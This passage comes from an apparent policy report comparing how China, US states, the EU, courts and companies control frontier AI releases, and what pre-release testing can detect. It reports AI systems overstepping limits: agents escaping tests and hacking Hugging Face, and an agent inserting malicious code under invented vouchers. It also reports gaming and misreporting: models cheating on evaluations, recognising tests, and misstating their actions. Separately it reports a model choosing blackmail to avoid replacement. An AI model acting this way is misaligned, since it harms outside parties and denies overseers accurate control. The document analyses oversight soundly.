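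The government took its first formal step on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries jointly issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). The announcement proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. A temporary registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad or licenses it to foreigners. This registration is separate from the internet regulator's review of public services.

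China's draft revision of its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports covers some dangers that its domestic tests omit. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said one reason for the revision was to keep AI under human control. But the spokesperson also promised automatic licences for open-source releases, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. With automatic licences, officials would learn about a release but would not have time to test the model.

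Two leading companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the interim registration, open releases and foreign licensing within six days of the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article from an account linked to the state broadcaster. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available to download by then.

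The draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app or over the internet. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, treated remote use as an export. The draft is therefore much milder than the restrictions officials reportedly discussed in the summer, and the companies may have helped to soften it. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the text reflected many of the concerns companies had raised.

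The draft's thresholds include more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters and capability among the top ten in the world. A capability ranking could cover an efficient model that a computing threshold misses, as the computing thresholds in the American bills would miss several of Anthropic's models. But a ranking is relative, so a model could drop out of the top ten as rivals improve, even though it remains just as capable of hacking.

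## Release without government approval in US states and the European Union

The laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do not require government approval before release, but developers must publish safety documents and report serious incidents or face penalties. In China, developers in practice wait for a registration number before they offer a chatbot to the public.

CSIS found the same four duties in all these laws. A developer must write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, assess each model's dangerous capabilities and take measures to reduce the risk. The laws differ more in how they treat accidents and violations:

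| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
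| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What California learns from developers

SB 53 imposes its strictest requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and decide whether to release a model. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments, but they can do this on the day of release. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones.

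The law requires a company to follow its own framework. If a company promises to hold back a certain kind of model and then releases one, the attorney general can sue. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague. The company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion a year in revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum European penalty for the same company would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue.

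In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its safety framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. Outsiders could raise the question only because the framework was public.

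In July of that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI did not discover this until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the leading developers.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the hack. A company must report a loss of control only if that loss kills or injures someone. The company must also report a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers could fall outside both definitions.

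*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. It argues that because AI changes so fast, legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials the means to check them. But the report also argues that California needs fuller information about serious incidents and more capacity to evaluate models.

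Measured against the law's aim, the first year was a partial success at best. Much of what the public knows about the summer's incidents came from company announcements and newspapers. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much more the state knew.

### The ban that New York dropped

New York came closest to forbidding some releases outright. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The developer would still have made the first judgement without seeking approval, but the attorney general could have gone to court to stop the release, which would have created a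 veto point in state law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer that discloses a serious risk and releases the model anyway may now comply with the act, as long as its own framework permits the release.

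In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this "kill switch" requirement. Legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they became law. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which otherwise takes a similarly light approach. Outside evaluation gives the state a second opinion on the developer's claims but no power to block the model's release.

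CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed while those that followed existing industry practice became law. Developers under these laws have little reason to lobby officials over a particular release, because no official has to approve it. They used their influence when legislators were writing the rules.

### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signatories agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model, though they can sometimes send the full version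 up to 15 business days later. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

The AI Office can read the report, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. The Commission's main power applies after release. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". Although this is formally a request, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

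The wording of Article 93 of the AI Act makes a recall easier to justify than a milder measure. The Commission can ask a developer to take steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about the model, but the article sets no such condition for a recall. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can end the matter by making the developer's own promises binding. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, left these provisions unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026.

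The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It still prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence of formal powers that starts with a demand for documents, and the AI Office has so far used only this first step. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

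In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face hack and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

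The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open that month or slip into January. If the Commission does open a formal case, it will have taken about five months from the July incidents to do so. The US Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models within three days of their release, but without a published standard or written reasons.

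Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. If the exclusion applies, the Commission could recall a model from customers but could do little about an accident inside the company that built it.

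Staffing is another limit. The enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Because models can be released without approval, a staff shortage is more likely to cause the unit to miss dangers than to delay releases.

### Who can stop a release inside the company

In these jurisdictions, normally only the developer can block a model's release. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety specialists reviews test results under a policy called the Preparedness Framework and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them and can halt a release.

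The committee's power has some legal backing. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring plan. They required the committee to remain part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can halt a release even if the Preparedness Framework would allow it, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the for-profit company's board. But most of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards at the time, so the committee was less independent than its position suggests. The attorneys general could impose these conditions because states supervise charities, and they have no similar power over Google or Meta.

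Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies when a model reaches a "critical capability level", such as the ability to give substantial help with a cyberattack. Staff must then write a *safety case*, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must accept it before general release. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who had to inform the board.

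These rules affect what companies sell. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing, then gave it the first "critical" cybersecurity rating under the Preparedness Framework in *Path to Astra* (2026). The rating means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it in September but kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic and Google also limit access to their most capable cyber models, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

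The September accord at the White House, formally the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, adds to these internal checks. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that, besides the audits, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how reliably a model follows its developer's intentions). They also promised to give the staff who oversee the models enough power to keep the models from hacking. Although the accord is voluntary, regulators might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. However, Duball notes that President Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, which polices such practices, off his list of bodies that could deal with bad actors.

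### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The most visible case of a company vetoing its own release came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what a user had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jain also said that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back. These faults are worse in combination, because a user who receives a false report may never learn that the model exceeded its authority.

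OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson considers the suspicion that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity. He points out that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns, which makes that motive less likely.

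The decision is still weak evidence that internal checks work under ordinary conditions. It came during a public crisis over rogue agents, on the same day that Florida asked a judge to restrict OpenAI and one day before the White House accord. OpenAI might have released the same model if there had been no crisis.

Outsiders could confirm little beyond the fact that the model was not released in October. They could not test it, so they had to rely on OpenAI's account of how far it fell short and whether the company had judged earlier models by the same standard. They also could not check how OpenAI used the model internally. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

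Tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, show why an outside check would matter. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests of Astra on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, when Astra was already on sale. Jackson reports that the institute found Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results could be correct, because the tests differed, but OpenAI's summary alone would have given readers a more reassuring picture.

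### Warnings and checks that failed

OpenAI's managers had paid less attention to other warnings. The New York Times reported in September that staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before the Hugging Face hack. According to Duball's summary of emails the newspaper had seen, executives wanted faster testing, and the tests then took place without appropriate security checks.

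The Hugging Face hack happened during testing, when there was no release to approve, so a committee that decides on releases would have met too late to prevent it, however strict its standard. State laws that define deployment as giving a model to outsiders have the same gap, although California's reports on internal use reduce it slightly.

An earlier case involved the joint Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The board had the formal power to veto releases but could not use it in this case because it did not know about the test.

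A company can also change its own safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It now promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful rivals went ahead. That may be right, but Anthropic's restraint now depends partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

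### Asking a judge to stop development

Courts can stop a release even where no AI law gives an official that power. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court prohibit business practices that are unfair or break another law.

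Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack outside computers or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call these practices a public nuisance, an old legal claim against activities that endanger the community.

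The nonprofits want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A second order would forbid the companies to let AI systems direct research into more capable successors. Unlike a release rule, these orders would cover work that the companies never release.

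To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. One of the nonprofits says it diverted resources from other work to deal with AI risks, and in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association. The defendants may argue that California's legislature considered frontier AI when it passed SB 53 and chose disclosure over prohibition. Courts will not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has permitted, but SB 53 does not clearly permit all the conduct alleged in the complaint.

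Even a sympathetic judge would find the order difficult to apply. A model can be better than its predecessor at chemistry and worse at hacking, so the court would need to decide what "more capable" means. The order could also block a model that was more capable and safer, while the older one stayed on sale.

The developers can continue unless the judge orders them to stop. As of 13 November, no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. In environmental lawsuits, opponents could stop a project by showing that an agency's study was inadequate, but these plaintiffs must show that the companies' conduct is itself unlawful.

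Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has taken a similar route, suing OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked a court in Highlands County to bar the company from developing new models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The motion was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but Jackson also mentions earlier pauses over safety concerns.

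Many people could bring such cases, including the attorney general of any state. Each would have to persuade a judge, which makes it harder to extract a concession with a weak claim. A developer might still settle if it feared that a judge in one county could stop its work nationwide.

### Speed, learning and liability

The clearest advantage of letting developers decide is speed. A safe model reaches users as soon as it is ready, without the months of waiting common in China. The developer also knows more about its model than any official and can act on that knowledge at once. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without needing a regulator to build a case first.

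Another argument for release without approval is that regulators learn from real use. If incident reports show which harms models cause often and which they hardly ever cause, legislators can write rules for only the common ones. This works well when the developer can correct a mistake, for example by withdrawing a model that gives bad medical advice, but badly if the developer has published the weights or if the first serious incident is a biological attack.

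Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful even if nobody reviews its models. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes should take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs cite SB 53 to counter the defence that the company's agents acted on their own.

That incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell made this point in 1984 when comparing liability with safety regulation. Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worth taking. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, and it would save money by skipping the precaution.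 The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing as warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Jackson makes the broader objection that the public should not have to rely on companies with strong financial reasons to release their models. OpenAI's restraint does not bind Google, Meta or SpaceX, which he thinks have even more reason to hurry because they are behind. This is the unilateralist's curse again. If five developers decide independently, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding back a similarly dangerous model, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases it.

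Developers could reduce that risk by agreeing to wait for one another, and some of their chief executives support slowing down, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). But an agreement among competitors to delay products can break antitrust law. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

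## What testing before release can and cannot detect

Officials, judges and company boards who decide on a release rely on tests of the model, so poor tests will mislead them under any of the designs compared so far. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked in *An FDA for AI?* how much of the FDA's method would work for frontier models.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell use *approval regulation* to mean a permission regime in which the company must also test its product. The company's duty to test and the regulator's power to refuse reinforce each other. Because the company cannot sell the product without the tests, it runs more of them than it otherwise would, and runs them the way the regulator wants.

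Testing before release works for drugs partly because a molecule stays the same after approval. AI developers and their customers keep changing a model by retraining it or connecting it to new tools, so Carpenter and Ezell expected regulators to struggle to define what they were approving. Two later Anthropic products support their view. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but vetted users of Mythos get looser safeguards in biology and, later, cybersecurity. A regulator who approved the weights would still have to decide who could use them with which safeguards.

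The harms of AI are also less certain than those of drugs. FDA reviewers know that many drugs strain the liver, and they can estimate how often. AI testers mostly check for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. Their objection now applies less to hacking, because testers can have a model attempt a realistic attack and see how far it gets, but it still applies to what a model might do without being asked.

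Carpenter and Ezell's third concern was that AI risks can spread. A bad drug harms the people who take it, whereas thieves could copy a model's weights, and developers could move to a country with weaker rules. They therefore thought AI regulation would need more international coordination than drug regulation does.

Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out an approval regime. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators might notice a developer who failed to report it, and high costs might leave few developers to watch. Detection by data centre operators now looks less likely, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less computing power than the threshold in the House bill. Carpenter and Ezell also expected regulators to learn from lighter rules first. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect products and remove them from the market, decades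 before companies had to file evidence in advance.

Their point about the power to refuse has held up best. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A few weeks earlier, AISI had published embarrassing findings about the previous version. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, AISI had no power to require testing.

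### What government testers see, and for how long

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, but they have to test the safeguards themselves separately.

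Both institutes depend on developers for access, and often get it only days before release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that developers and testers have disclosed. They include work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the biosecurity group SecureBio:

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
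| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under Europe's code of practice, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks, almost seven times as long as AISI had with Opus 4.6. Another tester, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Many developers do not disclose testing times, so these cases may not be typical.

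Budgets also limit what tests can detect. AISI found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that the most informative tests may be expensive. A test may therefore miss capabilities that a determined attacker could find by spending more than the tester did.

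Outsiders see only some of the test results. In June 2026 Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to reverse this. At least one result has come out since, a joint assessment with AISI in July of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In Britain, a minister told Parliament in January that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

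### Dangers found before release and after it

The clearest success for testing before release was Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, to partners doing defensive work. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Testing led to a restricted release, as it was meant to when it found serious risks, but Anthropic was both the main tester and the decision-maker.

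Government testers have also helped developers fix weaknesses. Anthropic said in 2025 that officials had searched early versions of its systems for ways around the safeguards, and that it had changed its defences in response. Neither Anthropic nor the testers has published a count of these fixes, so it is hard to say how many dangerous releases they prevented.

A serious failure became known in July 2026, after Mythos 5 had been released to selected organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge inside simulated networks. Across 122 runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code, and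 AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures overstate the evidence, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity and some agents reused accounts left behind by earlier agents. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access open, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the task look impossible. The agent may at times have believed that its whole environment was fictional.

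Even so, the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. Before the June release, testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards, but they mainly examined what people might get the model to do rather than what it might do on its own initiative. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cyber tests. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 per cent. Anthropic cautions that those simulations do not predict behaviour in ordinary use.

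Testing before release has so far been better at finding a model's capabilities than at predicting its behavior. METR says its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol concentrated on capability, which it considers the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, because the faults OpenAI reported concerned honesty and staying within instructions.

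### Models that recognise or cheat on a test

A test before release is useful only if the model behaves in roughly the same way after release. Some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour when tested, according to the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Systems Now Hide Dangerous Capabilities During Testing* (2026). Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated test environment, and the agent worked out which organisation was running the test despite some countermeasures.

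Cheating also distorts results, because a model that finds the answer by breaking the rules can look more capable than it is. AISI gave five models 475 runs each on hacking tasks, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat in some runs. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes these rates as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some attempts. Asking the models afterwards did not help much, since they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

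METR (2026) found that the way cheating is counted could change a result by a factor of more than 20. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A rule that blocked models above 48 hours would therefore have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol under the first method but not under the other two.

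METR considered none of these figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's highest risk level for self-improvement. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed the model's misbehaviour, since a company that catches minor deception might catch worse. But METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. A regulator could therefore see less misbehaviour in testing without knowing whether the model was safer.

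Developers can also limit what outside testers publish. OpenAI reviewed METR's text before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after the review, but warns the public not to treat its work as formal oversight.

Artificial tests can produce false alarms too. In an Anthropic study, models in invented office scenarios sometimes chose blackmail to avoid being replaced. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes one of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, as saying that the team closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, though the models could still have accepted being replaced. This is a fair way to learn whether blackmail is possible, but a regulator who blocked a model because of the result would need to know how often ordinary users create such a situation.

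### Four limits on any release gate

Some harm happens before there is a release to approve, as in the Hugging Face hack, so better release tests would not prevent it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service while the security firm Irregular was testing it. Ordinary work inside the company carries risks too. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls or launching other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored. In 10 million responses, that rate could still mean up to 1,000 cases. Carpenter and Ezell raised the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs as well as for release, but officials would then have to decide on a training run before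 there was a finished model to test.

An approval can also go out of date. AISI reported on Mythos Preview in April, and by 13 May it had reportedly seen Mythos complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, the first frontier model to do so (Tech Jacks Solutions, *AI Safety News*). *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the model's capabilities had improved substantially since the version AISI first tested. A customer can also change the risk without changing the weights, by giving a model passwords, network access and permission to act. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes the *model* from the *system* built around it, because one model can support many systems with different risks. Retesting every combination would be impossible, so a regulator would have to specify which changes need a new review.

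Published weights present a harder problem because nobody can recall them. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If American regulators blocked a closed model for its hacking ability, an open model from abroad might offer the same ability within months, though the delay could still give defenders time to repair their systems. Developers can try to make open models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI found that this worked on protein models, but that further training might undo it.

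Testers also tend to make the same mistakes. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in frontier evaluations. The accidents at AISI, OpenAI and Irregular had different immediate causes, but each tester seems to have underestimated what a current model would do with a route to the internet. Government institutes are working on common methods through an international network, which makes their results easier to compare but could lead them to miss the same problems. Carpenter and Ezell warn that too much uniformity would stop regulators from learning from each other's experiments. A second institute adds little if it runs the same tests on the same version. If a quarter of dangerous models behave well whenever they recognise a test, tests they recognise will catch at most three quarters of them, however many are run.

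### Staged release, monitoring and recall

Supporters of lighter regulation can reply that a single test does not have to catch everything. A developer can give a model to a few trusted users first, watch what happens, widen access gradually and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few trusted users first, and its same-day shutdown of Fable 5 shows that a developer can also withdraw a model.

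Staged release is more likely than testing beforehand to reveal rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions. A tester who runs 475 sessions has less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, and finding no failures in those sessions would rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 160, at 95 per cent confidence. A limited release that produced 100,000 sessions would almost certainly include the failure, probably about ten times. Staged release is therefore a good way to find a fault that damages someone's files, but it might itself cause a disaster if a single failure could start an epidemic.

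The trusted users who get early access in a staged release are also unrepresentative. They have passed background checks and mostly want the model to work as intended, so they may never try what a criminal would try on the first day of general release. This kind of release is therefore better at detecting accidents than misuse.

Monitoring also has to be fast. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI stopped its tests only on 28 July, within an hour of a security alert. General network monitoring caught the activity because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, though it is now adding one. If a specialist institute can miss such activity for three days, a company with millions of customers could miss it for longer, although a developer has the advantage of seeing everything its hosted model does.

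Companies can easily neglect promises to study a product after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31 per cent. An AI regulator that approves a model on condition of later monitoring would need to penalise developers that fail to do it, for example by automatically withdrawing their permission to widen access.

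Staged release therefore seems to complement testing well when models are hosted and their failures are recoverable. It cannot replace a strict test before a developer publishes weights, and it does not address accidents during training or internal use unless monitoring starts at those stages.

### The error rates that would settle the comparison

The earlier example assumed that each reviewer passes 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones. Nobody knows the real figures for frontier AI. To compare a veto, a permission regime and release without approval properly, researchers would need at least these measurements for each kind of hazard:

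- how often tests pass a model that is in fact dangerous, and how often they flag one that is safe enough
- how often two testers miss the same danger, compared with what chance would predict
- how much of the harm comes from internal use, later changes or published weights, which a release decision would not have prevented
- how long monitoring takes to detect a failure, and how much damage happens before someone stops it

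Real releases will not provide enough data to estimate the first two figures soon. A conventional trial would need about 60 dangerous models for each test to tell a test that misses 10 per cent of dangerous models from one that misses 30 per cent. CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026, and most of those models were presumably not dangerous in the relevant way. Carpenter and Ezell considered this obstacle perhaps the most important, since drug approval depends on large samples and well-defined harms.

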